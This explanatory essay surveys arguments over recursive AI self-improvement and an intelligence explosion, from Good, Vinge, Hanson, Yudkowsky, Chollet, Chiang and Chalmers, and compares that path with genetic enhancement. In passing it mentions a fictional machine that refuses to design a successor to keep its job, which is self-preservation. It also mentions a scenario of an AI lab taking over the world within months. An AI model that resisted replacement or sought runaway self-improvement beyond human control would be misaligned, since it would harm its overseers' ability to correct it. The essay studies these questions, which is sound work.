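# Machine self-improvement, intellectual productivity, and whether an intelligence explosion would precede genetic enhancement

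## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Machine self-improvement is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to build better AI systems. It already happens in a modest way, as AI companies use their models to help write the code for later ones and to look for cheaper ways of training them. Most of the argument concerns a larger possibility, usually called an intelligence explosion. A machine good enough at designing machines might design a better one, the better one might do the same, and the process might continue until machines far surpassed human ability.

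Two related questions concern the use of intelligence to increase intelligence. The first is whether AI systems can make themselves or their successors more intelligent, or can only increase the amount of intellectual work done, and under what conditions such gains would lead to further gains. The second is whether an explosion of machine intelligence would come before people become more intelligent by genetic means. An AI system that does AI research is part of what it studies, as is a geneticist who studies the inheritance of intelligence.

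The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the connection more than sixty years ago. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected machines to bring an explosive advance in science, but he allowed that their intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case the main hope would lie with "specially bred men and women". He guessed that there would be no ceiling, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses worked on it. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a network that does so along with its users, a very close link between person and computer, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

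### Good's argument

The version that later writers quote came three years after the first. In outline, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
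4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 is fairly safe. People will have designed the first such machine, and the machine is by definition better at design than any of them. (There is a small gap, since a whole industry rather than one clever person will have built it, but "far surpass" leaves some room.)

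Good called step 4 unquestionable, but it needs a premise that he did not supply. Step 3 yields one better machine. An explosion requires that machine to design a third, the third a fourth, and so on, with gains that do not shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second 110, the third 115 and the fourth 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection in economic terms: the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for some input that better machines do not provide.

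The missing premise is the "proportionality thesis", on which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers. It holds that, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that they can design. The argument works if something like this thesis is true. The definition of ultraintelligence doesn't guarantee that it is, and most of the later literature on the subject is in effect an attempt to find out.

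Good did answer two other objections. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This was the closest he came to estimating how much intelligence would increase with more spending, and he gave no evidence for it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

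In his 1962 essay, Good imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be "an explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. In 1965 he applied the same word to an intelligence explosion. A great many machines of ordinary ability, working cheaply and without sleep, might produce explosive progress in science without an intelligence explosion.

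### More work, or work that nobody could do before

An insurance office whose clerks settle claims by hand could find a way to employ twice as many clerks on the same payroll, and it would then settle twice as many claims. A rival could instead work out how to price flood cover. No claims clerk knows how to do this, so the rival could not have offered flood cover before, however many clerks it hired.

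Doubling the clerks corresponds to an *efficiency gain*, an improvement that lets an AI system do more of the tasks it can already do with the same amount of computing. For example, if engineers halve the computing that a model needs, its owner can run two copies where one ran before. Learning to price floods corresponds to a *capability gain*, an improvement that lets a system do tasks it could not do before, however much computing it used. An example is a new model that proves a theorem no number of copies of the old one would have proved. *Intellectual productivity* is the amount of intellectual work done per unit of time, labour or computing. An efficiency gain raises it without changing the worker's ability.

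Vinge made a similar distinction. He called a mind of human quality running very fast "weak superhumanity", and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses humans in more than speed. As an example, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of its thoughts would produce one human insight.

The distinction between efficiency and intelligence matters for reading the formal work, because efficiency is much easier to measure and modellers often use it instead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical paper on the mathematics of the subject, points out that a model built on computing efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. Such a model may still serve as a lower bound, since AI systems that could improve their efficiency might also work on their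 intelligence. Whether the distinction holds is disputed, because enough workers, given enough time, might make a discovery that seemed to require greater intelligence.

### Four claims that often share a name

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. Definitions vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly everything people have ever made, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, to cover a system that edits its own files, one that builds an entirely new system, research in which people still do almost everything, and gains that soon taper off. The broad sense is useful because it leaves open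 what the process leads to.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is the stronger claim that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing hardware. Computer chips show that a technology can help to improve itself without this happening. For decades, engineers have designed each generation of chips on computers that run on earlier ones. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report from earlier economic research that steady progress in semiconductors, as in some other industries, has taken an ever-growing research effort. If that effort stopped growing, progress would slow down.

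Even a very large speed-up need not sustain itself. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped adding to its pace, the world would get a decade of progress every year, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers dangerous in itself, but progress would follow the same curve as before on a shorter timescale. Full automation would not guarantee a self-sustaining speed-up either, because machines could do all of AI research and each advance could still be harder than the one before.

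An *intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability. Acceleration alone is not enough, because it could end early or stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems get rapidly better at tuning algorithms, which is all that the loop requires, but improve much less at the rest of what people do for a living. Definitions also differ. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the term by its outcome, a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for models in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. A rise that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would meet only the first definition.

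Some related terms come up constantly in this debate:

- A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of hardware fixed.
- A *bottleneck* is an input that other inputs cannot replace, so that its scarcity limits the whole. If every new idea needs a month-long experiment on scarce chips, a million extra machine researchers will mostly wait in line.
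- The *returns to research*, written *r*, are the number of times a measure of AI progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest models, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if *r* is above 1.

*Singularity* has the least settled meaning of these terms. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in conversation for a point that ever-accelerating technology seemed to be approaching, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered the essential feature to be the arrival of minds greater than human, which would make all existing models of the future useless. Muehlhauser and Salamon treat "technological singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky objects to equating the two because people now also use "singularity" for a general economic speed-up,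 which can be enormous without anyone in the economy becoming smarter. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of scanned human brains do the work and the world economy doubles in a matter of months.

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity if it passes every finite level before some fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed in two years, and machine researchers running on them then need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. According to the paper, probably no one in the field expects this literally to happen. If a model has a singularity, it must stop describing the world accurately by that date.

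### Measuring machines and predicting people

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known series of time horizons, based on routine professional tasks done on a computer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns against treating time horizon as a scale of intelligence, because a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

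*Genetic enhancement* means raising people's expected intelligence by selecting among embryos or editing their DNA. Selection picks from the genomes that two parents happen to produce, while editing changes a genome. The definition includes "expected" because genes influence a child's intelligence but do not fully determine it. When Good wrote in 1962, selective breeding was the only method available for him to consider.

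A *polygenic score* predicts a trait from many genetic variants, each with a small effect. Researchers compare the DNA of a large number of people whose trait they have measured, estimate how much each variant is associated with a higher or lower value, and add up the estimates for the variants that a particular person or embryo carries. The prediction is an average for people with that score, and individuals vary widely around that average.

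### What "before" means

Whether an intelligence explosion would come before genetic enhancement can depend on what counts as the arrival of enhancement. It could mean the first use of the technology or the time when enhanced people are old enough to do research. An example of first use would be a couple having a child from an embryo they chose for its predicted intelligence.

A childhood and an education separate the first use of enhancement from the first research by an enhanced person. An embryo chosen in 2027 becomes a twenty-five-year-old in about 2053. If an intelligence explosion began in 2040, when the enhanced child was about twelve, it would come after the first use but before the first research. The later date is the one that matters for Good's idea that bred geniuses might break through a ceiling on machine intelligence, since they would first have to be old enough to do research.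 The earlier date matters for the question of which technology society will have to deal with first, though the first use could involve a gain too small for anybody to notice.

The comparison also needs a date for the machine side. A forecast may refer to the start of an acceleration or to the point when machines are far beyond human ability, which may come years later.

### The range of answers

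Yudkowsky sorts the possibilities for machines by the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI system improves when it uses its abilities to improve itself. Low returns lead to a "fizzle", in which even a machine as able as von Neumann achieves little because the easy discoveries are gone, and life goes on much as before. Returns around the break-even point lead to a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky associates this view with Hanson. High returns lead to an intelligence explosion, in which one system rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware and quickly becomes much more capable than the others. He describes these as points on a spectrum that combines several independent questions into one dimension.

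An intelligence explosion might come before anyone uses genetic enhancement, after its first use but before the enhanced children grow up, or only once enhanced adults have joined the research. The explosion, genetic enhancement, or both might never happen. The answers to the two questions may also depend on each other. In Yudkowsky's fizzle, attempts to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering fail along with the machines, because most of what people call intelligence turns out to be impossible or not worthwhile to reproduce. With Good's bred geniuses, by contrast, success with people makes success with machines possible.

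## Arguments over whether more intelligence is more than higher productivity

Both sides accept that AI can raise intellectual productivity, but they disagree about whether a more intelligent worker contributes anything that more or faster ordinary work could not. If so, a machine that raises its own intelligence differs from every earlier technology, and past economic growth is a poor guide to its effects. Otherwise, AI is the latest of many tools that people have used to make better tools, and its effects should resemble those of earlier tools, though they may come faster.

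Much of the dispute goes back to late 2008, when Hanson, Yudkowsky and two guests argued about it in more than fifty blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for very fast AI self-improvement.

### The part that people could not change

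Yudkowsky notes that farming, science and computers each made later discoveries easier, so gains built on gains for thousands of years. But people could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level processing in the brain. A machine could improve the equivalent parts of itself, so he expects its growth curve to rise far more steeply than humanity's. The website Intelligence Explosion similarly states that "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not".

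The speed of such a loop depends on how long each gain takes to become an input. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor sustains itself if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them the average was only 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the example to separate gains that an AI system could reinvest at once, for instance by rewriting its software or running on more of the world's existing computers, from gains that have to wait for a new chip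 factory, and he doesn't present it as evidence about minds.

All this assumes that the brain held people back, and that a machine could improve its own equivalent more easily than people can improve theirs. The first assumption is weaker than it sounds, because people have also learned to think better. In *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall counts the scientific method, writing and printing as improvements in humanity's ability to learn. Somebody trained in statistics can solve problems that an untrained person with an equally good brain can't. So people have long been gaining capabilities without any change to the brain, and Yudkowsky's loop would add to a loop that already existed.

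An early program called EURISKO gives reason to doubt the second assumption. It worked with rules of thumb and could modify them, including the rules for making new rules. According to Intelligence Explosion, a program like this makes some improvements to itself, the improved rules make a few more, and then the improvements stop. A program that can change its own code also needs to know what to change.

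The language models of 2025 and 2026 are in between. Developers can enlarge the network, run it on faster chips or change how they train it, none of which is possible with a brain. But what a model has learned is stored in billions of numbers set by training, and no person or model can yet interpret them well enough to make the model cleverer by editing them directly. An AI system that helps design its successor therefore works much as a human researcher does. It proposes a change, somebody trains a model with that change, and the results show whether it helped. The new loop exists, but much of it runs through training that takes weeks or months and a lot of hardware, which slows the loop as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

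### Whether enough ordinary workers equal one outstanding one

Few people would expect ten thousand first-year physics students to come up with general relativity by working on gravity for a year. This is the usual reason for thinking that quantity does not replace quality. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, reports that physicists generally think somebody else would eventually have found special relativity if Einstein had not, because the experimental evidence was already there. General relativity might have taken much longer because there was far less evidence to prompt it, although astronomers already knew of a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

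Einstein's example shows only that ordinary physicists would have needed far more time and resources to do the same work, not that they could never have done it.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule of succession to explain what a more general intelligence would be. The rule is a simple method of predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. With enough tosses, its estimate approaches the bias of any coin. But suppose the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails. A person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss with near-certainty, while the rule settles on a 1/3 probability of heads for every toss. Running a million copies of the rule, or running it a million times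 as fast, would not change that prediction.

Ordinary minds are only partly like Laplace's rule, because people can learn a better method once somebody has found it, and a large enough crowd might include the person who finds it. Whether adding ordinary workers can substitute for greater intelligence depends on how open-ended those workers' abilities are and how well they can combine their efforts.

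Yudkowsky's example of combining efforts is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum under the lead of four chess masters. This is only one game, and one can imagine better ways to pool chess talent than a forum. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, which leaves the many brains poorly connected. If he is right, the game is weaker evidence about machines. Second Thoughts notes that AI systems might share memories directly, and that a team that needed another expert could copy an existing one. A crowd of machines might then replace an outstanding individual more often than a crowd of people can.

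The premise that quantity can't make up for ability is often false when a computer can check the answer, as it can with many programs and formal proofs. Developers can already have a model try such a problem thousands of times and keep an attempt that passes. The premise is more plausible for tasks with no easy way to check the answer, such as choosing which research project to pursue, where ten thousand attempts mainly produce proposals that someone has to choose from.

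### Small differences between brains

People with very similar brains achieve very different things. Some have inferred that the range of human intelligence is a narrow band on the scale of possible minds, and that AI would therefore cross it very quickly. Katja Grace rejects this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), written for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. She objects that the cleverest people may just be better copies of the same design everyone else has.

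She asks the reader to picture a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one might have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix. An amateur whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour would need far more than an afternoon to build a rocket car, because even the broken one contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, which the amateur has yet to do. Similarly, the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living brain, but AI passed the level of a dead person long ago without quickly reaching the level of a living one.

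Grace's other reason comes from evolution. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, then the amount of variation depends on how quickly mutations appear and how strongly natural selection removes them. People would vary just as much whether better minds were easy or hard to design. The variation would be evidence of how hard they are to design only if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better mind, and nobody has shown that it is.

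This seems to settle only how hard it is to get from a mediocre design to a brilliant one. The argument from human variation also includes the claim that somebody who is a little more able gets a great deal more done. Grace's rocket cars don't refute that claim, and Second Thoughts offers a mechanism for it. People do complex work by breaking it into steps. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many such layers. If one of the steps is too hard for the programmer, the project becomes impossible rather than slow. A modest increase in ability could therefore appear as a capability gain.

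The essay's example is an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between their front wheels at 15. The problem is to find how far the fly travels before the wheels meet. One method is to add up its trips, which are 12 miles, then a fifth of 12, then a fifth of that, and so on. An easier one is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. In a well-known story, von Neumann gave the answer immediately. The disappointed questioner supposed that he had heard the trick before, but von Neumann replied that he had simply summed the series. In this story about a genius, he used speed in place of the insight that other people need.

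Later events support the claim about payoff better than the one about cost. Second Thoughts observes that GPT-3 easily did tasks that were completely beyond GPT-2, and that the same happened with GPT-4. However, OpenAI used far more computing to train each of these models than the one before, so the gains did not come from a slight adjustment to a nearly identical machine. AI also has not gone suddenly from useless to superhuman at everything. By 2026 it had spent several years in roughly the intermediate stage it was predicted to skip, good enough for paid work but unreliable at a fair amount of it.

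### Tools that improve tools

Hanson doubts that the loop is new. He opened his debate with Yudkowsky by observing that people use tools to improve other tools, often in circles where one tool helps improve a second, which helps improve the first. When a circle is short and the help is strong, the tools improve together in what he calls a storm. Most storms run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

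He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and use each one to make the next, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something as momentous as the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard.

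Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly. For years Engelbart ran a skilled team that planned to use its tools to make better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of the century before almost anybody else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. In his view, tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

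Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He wanted to add "recursivity" to Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull ahead. By this he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. A mouse helps its inventor edit a document but leaves the inventor's mind as it was. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AI systems should build on their past successes any more than human teams with tools do.

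*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in which he makes a longer case. In the scenario he doubts, a small team makes a great discovery about the architecture (high-level design) of AI systems, keeps it secret and takes over the world within months. Hanson thinks this sounds like the plot of a comic book, and he lists fifteen reasons for doubt. He argues that architecture has mattered only modestly for performance in sixty years of AI research, and that brains resemble cities and ecosystems, where many capable parts matter more than the overall plan. He also argues that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but he agreed with a reader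 who complained that the studies Hanson cites are often much less conclusive than his wording suggests.

These are fifteen reasons to doubt a *local* explosion, in which one system gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Someone could accept all of them and still expect AI as a whole to become far more capable than people.

A more basic doubt is whether "intelligence" names a single thing that one could increase. Hanson raised it in his June 2011 essay "The Betterness Explosion". A hostile commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, paraphrased the idea as a proposal that one mechanism lies behind every kind of "betterness", so that turning it up would produce better tea, better cars and better planets. Hanson used this to mock the hope of a general theory of intelligence, and the commenter thought the comparison absurd. One relevant difference is that people who do well at one kind of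 mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests that the tasks share something. Hanson's explanation in *The Age of Em* is that every task draws on many separate parts of the brain, which would produce the correlation without any single mechanism behind it.

Current AI systems don't fully fit either of their views. Training on more text made language models better at translation, programming and exam questions at the same time, which makes intelligence look more like a single quantity than Hanson's comparison would suggest. However, most of the improvement has come from more data, more computing and a huge amount of detailed engineering. Nearly all of these models do share one major architectural discovery, the transformer, but Google researchers published that network design in 2017 and the whole industry adopted it. Hanson had named leaks of information as one of the main things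 that keep competitors level.

His premise about small insights has held up, but it may no longer support his conclusion. If AI progress requires thousands of small insights, a company with a hundred thousand cheap machine researchers could search for them in parallel, without relying on a community of outside users to find them by chance. Higher productivity alone might then speed up AI research considerably, even if no machine ever had an idea that a good engineer couldn't have had.

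### Two calculations

The novelist Ramez Naam tried to quantify AI self-improvement in "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", a guest post on Charlie Stross's blog. As Gwern quotes him, Naam compares designing minds to computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but chemical modelling is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the work grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence gets harder at that rate, Naam says, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

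Naam's 70% comes from the square root of two. If the work grows with the square of the intelligence to be built, a designer with twice the ability can build a mind of 1.41 units, which is about 70% of 2. But this assumes that a team with one unit of ability can build only a mind of one unit, and Naam's team has just built a mind of two. Starting from that result, the AI should be able to build a mind of 2.83 units, and its successors minds of 3.36 and then 3.67, approaching 4 but never reaching it. Each machine is better than its designer, contrary to what Naam says, but the gains shrink and there is no explosion, which was his main point.

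The argument depends on how fast the difficulty of designing a mind rises with its intelligence. Naam assumed that it rises with the square, a relationship he took from chemistry, and as of 2026 nobody has measured the rate for minds. His calculation also treats intelligence as a quantity of work from the outset, since it supposes an intelligence twice that of an entire team, and only a quantity of work can be compared that way. In a Gizmodo interview, *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, Naam said he fully believed smarter-than-human machines were possible but thought them much harder to build and further off than enthusiasts did. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question resembles Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

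Storrs Hall's calculation, in the Foresight Institute essay, concerns a single human-level AI system that has to decide how to use its time. It goes like this:

1. About 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers, and about 1% of those work in fields related to cognition, which makes 30,000 people.
2. Suppose that together they improve AI at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Storrs Hall's figures imply about 60% a year.
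3. Each of them then contributes 0.00002, or 0.002% a year.
4. A lone AI system as productive as one person could improve itself by no more than that.

The system would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. Waiting until it was good at designing chips wouldn't help, because the chip companies would have improved in the meantime. Storrs Hall says that buying hardware would be better even if the system put all its resources into self-improvement and the field needed only a hundredth as many researchers. Its own efforts would then improve it by 0.2% a year, compared with 60% from hardware bought on the market.

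Storrs Hall also considers a case he calls fanciful, in which the 30,000 researchers build a system that can do their jobs, resign, and use their salaries to run 30,000 copies of it on rented servers. Computing gets cheaper at the rate of Moore's law and software improves about as fast, so the copies' output more than triples every year and after ten years equals the work of some 5 billion people. He considers this an upper limit because memory, disks and communications improve at different speeds, and the slowest would hold back the rest.

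The fanciful case is now the more realistic of the two, because an AI company in 2026 runs many copies of the same model, sells the labour of most of them and can put the others to work on research. No single system has to choose between accountancy and self-study. Another of Storrs Hall's premises no longer holds. He reasoned in 2009 that if programming were easy for machines, programmers would already have assistants that drastically improved their performance, but they had none. Programmers now have assistants that write whole programs, and AI companies use them on their own code.

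The remaining assumption is that the machine is worth exactly one human. Storrs Hall assumed this because he thought most stories of an overnight explosion were circular, in that they gave the machine superhuman abilities at the start. His complaint about the stories is fair, but if every gain counts as more human-equivalents, the calculation can only produce a gain in productivity. It therefore can't be evidence that more intelligence is only higher productivity.

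### Civilisations and individuals

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) mainly that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. He wrote that no individual could build an AI system from nothing, because it takes a civilisation of billions, with its books, computers and mathematics. A single AI system would therefore be as unable as a single person to build something more intelligent than itself. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, but in Chollet's view its progress has long been roughly linear, because some part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs do not acquire exceptional power over the world. In a later interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that the idea of an explosion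 relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered the essay claim by claim in a reply for MIRI. Many of his answers follow the same pattern: a chimpanzee is also part of a larger system, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. On exceptional people, he replies that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal. All humans share one design, so the abilities of the best humans don't limit what another design could do. Grace made a similar point about the rocket cars, but she used it against people who expected an explosion, so human variation is poor evidence for either side.

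Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, against the claim that no single agent can outdo a civilisation. It started with none of the knowledge that generations of players had built up, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. This is a good counterexample to the general claim, but it may not carry over to AI research, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play an enormous number of games at little cost. A researcher who wants to know whether a new way of training models works may have to pay for a training run to find out. Yudkowsky says he sees no sharp line between the two kinds of problem and that no theorem establishes one. He is right that there is no such theorem, but its absence doesn't show that research is like Go.

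Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in the design of AI. Yudkowsky answered that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, he guessed progress would speed up about fifty times. If they instead had ordinary brains and computers a thousand times faster, he guessed it would speed up five times at most. Nobody has tested either estimate. The first is still a claim about productivity, since the researchers are faster but no cleverer, and by his estimate progress would speed up only a twentieth as much as their thinking.

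He agrees that science has recently advanced at a fairly steady pace, which he attributes to bureaucracy, but he points out that the world economy has grown exponentially.

In 2021 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" in the *New Yorker*. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang examines the worry that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves, and concludes that some of the alleged dangers of AI are unfounded. His central claim, which is close to Chollet's, is that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation, not individuals. de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agrees, but objects that one of Chiang's assumptions undoes the essay, because there is "more than one way to Rome".

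The claim is hard to fault as a description of human history. Whether it counts against an explosion of machine intelligence depends on whether the machines are more like an individual or a civilisation. One copy of a model is something like an individual, but a hundred thousand copies that divide up the work, keep records and build on one another's results are more like a small civilisation, and by Chiang's reasoning civilisations are what improve themselves. *Foom & Doom 1* similarly argues that groups of people build businesses and fly to the moon without angels to assign them tasks and keep the project on track, so groups of sufficiently general AI systems should not need people to do this for them.

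The same essay concedes that existing systems are far from this. None could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. So Chollet and Chiang are broadly right about the systems of 2025 and 2026, which learned largely from what people had written, run on hardware that people build and still rely on people to set the direction of long projects. Their argument gives no reason to expect this dependence to last. Nor does it rule out a large effect in the meantime, because gaining billions of cheap workers would change a civilisation a great deal even if none of them were geniuses.

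### How to tell the two kinds of gain apart

When a new model solves a problem that the old one could not, the gain could be in efficiency or in capability. To find out which, an observer would have to give the old model more copies, time and attempts, along with the best tools and instructions available. If its success rate rises to match the new model's, the gain was in efficiency, and its size is the extra computing the old model needed. If the success rate levels off well below the new model's, that is evidence of a gain in capability.

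Repeated failures can strengthen the evidence that an old model can't solve a problem at any price, but they can't prove it. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, ten attempts will almost certainly all fail, and the model will look incapable. Ten thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, provided that somebody can recognise it. If all ten thousand fail, the true success rate might be zero or one in a million. When nobody can easily recognise a right answer, the test also has to count the work of choosing among the attempts, so a difference in ability should show up sooner.

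Tests based on discoveries must also rule out that the model has read the answer. If a model produces general relativity today, this shows only that it has read about Einstein. It would be much stronger evidence if a model trained only on text from before 1915 produced the theory, or if a current model found something new in data that specialists had studied for years. Such discoveries would bear on how productive a superintelligent AI would be at AI research. Second Thoughts leaves open whether it would be three times as productive as people or a thousand times. Three times would be about right if progress consists mostly of many small successes that each require a lot of straightforward work. A thousand times would be possible if people routinely overlook breakthroughs they could have found in the data they already have.

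The most direct test would have AI systems design their own successors. Two teams would get the same hardware for experiments, the same data and the same deadline, and each would train the best successor it could. One team would consist of a few copies of a strong model. The other would consist of copies of a weaker model, first as many as the same money would buy, then ten times and a hundred times as many. If the larger team's successor eventually matched the smaller team's, the strong model's intelligence would be equivalent only to having more workers. If it kept falling short however many copies were added, the strong model would have contributed something that extra workers could not. Researchers could then have the two successors design successors of their own, and see whether the gap between the two lines widens or closes.

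## The conditions under which self-improvement accelerates

When AI systems design their own successors, progress speeds up if each gain shortens the time to the next, and slows down if each gain lengthens it. Philosophers have mostly argued informally about which to expect. More recently, economists have used equations from the study of economic growth, which help separate objections that, if correct, would rule out an intelligence explosion from those that would only make it later or smaller.

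### Chalmers's premise

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers tried to supply the premise missing from Good's argument with the proportionality thesis, which holds that skill at designing intelligent systems increases in proportion to the designer's own intelligence. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. The thesis implies that it is also 10% better at designing intelligent systems, so it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If such percentages make sense, the seventy-third machine in this series would be about a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

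Chalmers's argument requires a long series of machines because it concerns a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers this level of intelligence typical of what people who expect an explosion have in mind, and argues that they have not supported the growth needed to reach it.

The thesis describes growth per generation of machines and doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each takes a year, seventy-three generations take seventy-three years, and intelligence grows at a steady 10% a year. Thorstad calculates that at a steady 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. For the percentage growth rate to rise, either the gains must grow from one generation to the next or the generations must get shorter.

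Chalmers expects the gains to grow. He thinks a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to a next increase of much more than 10%, and he offers Alan Turing as evidence. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

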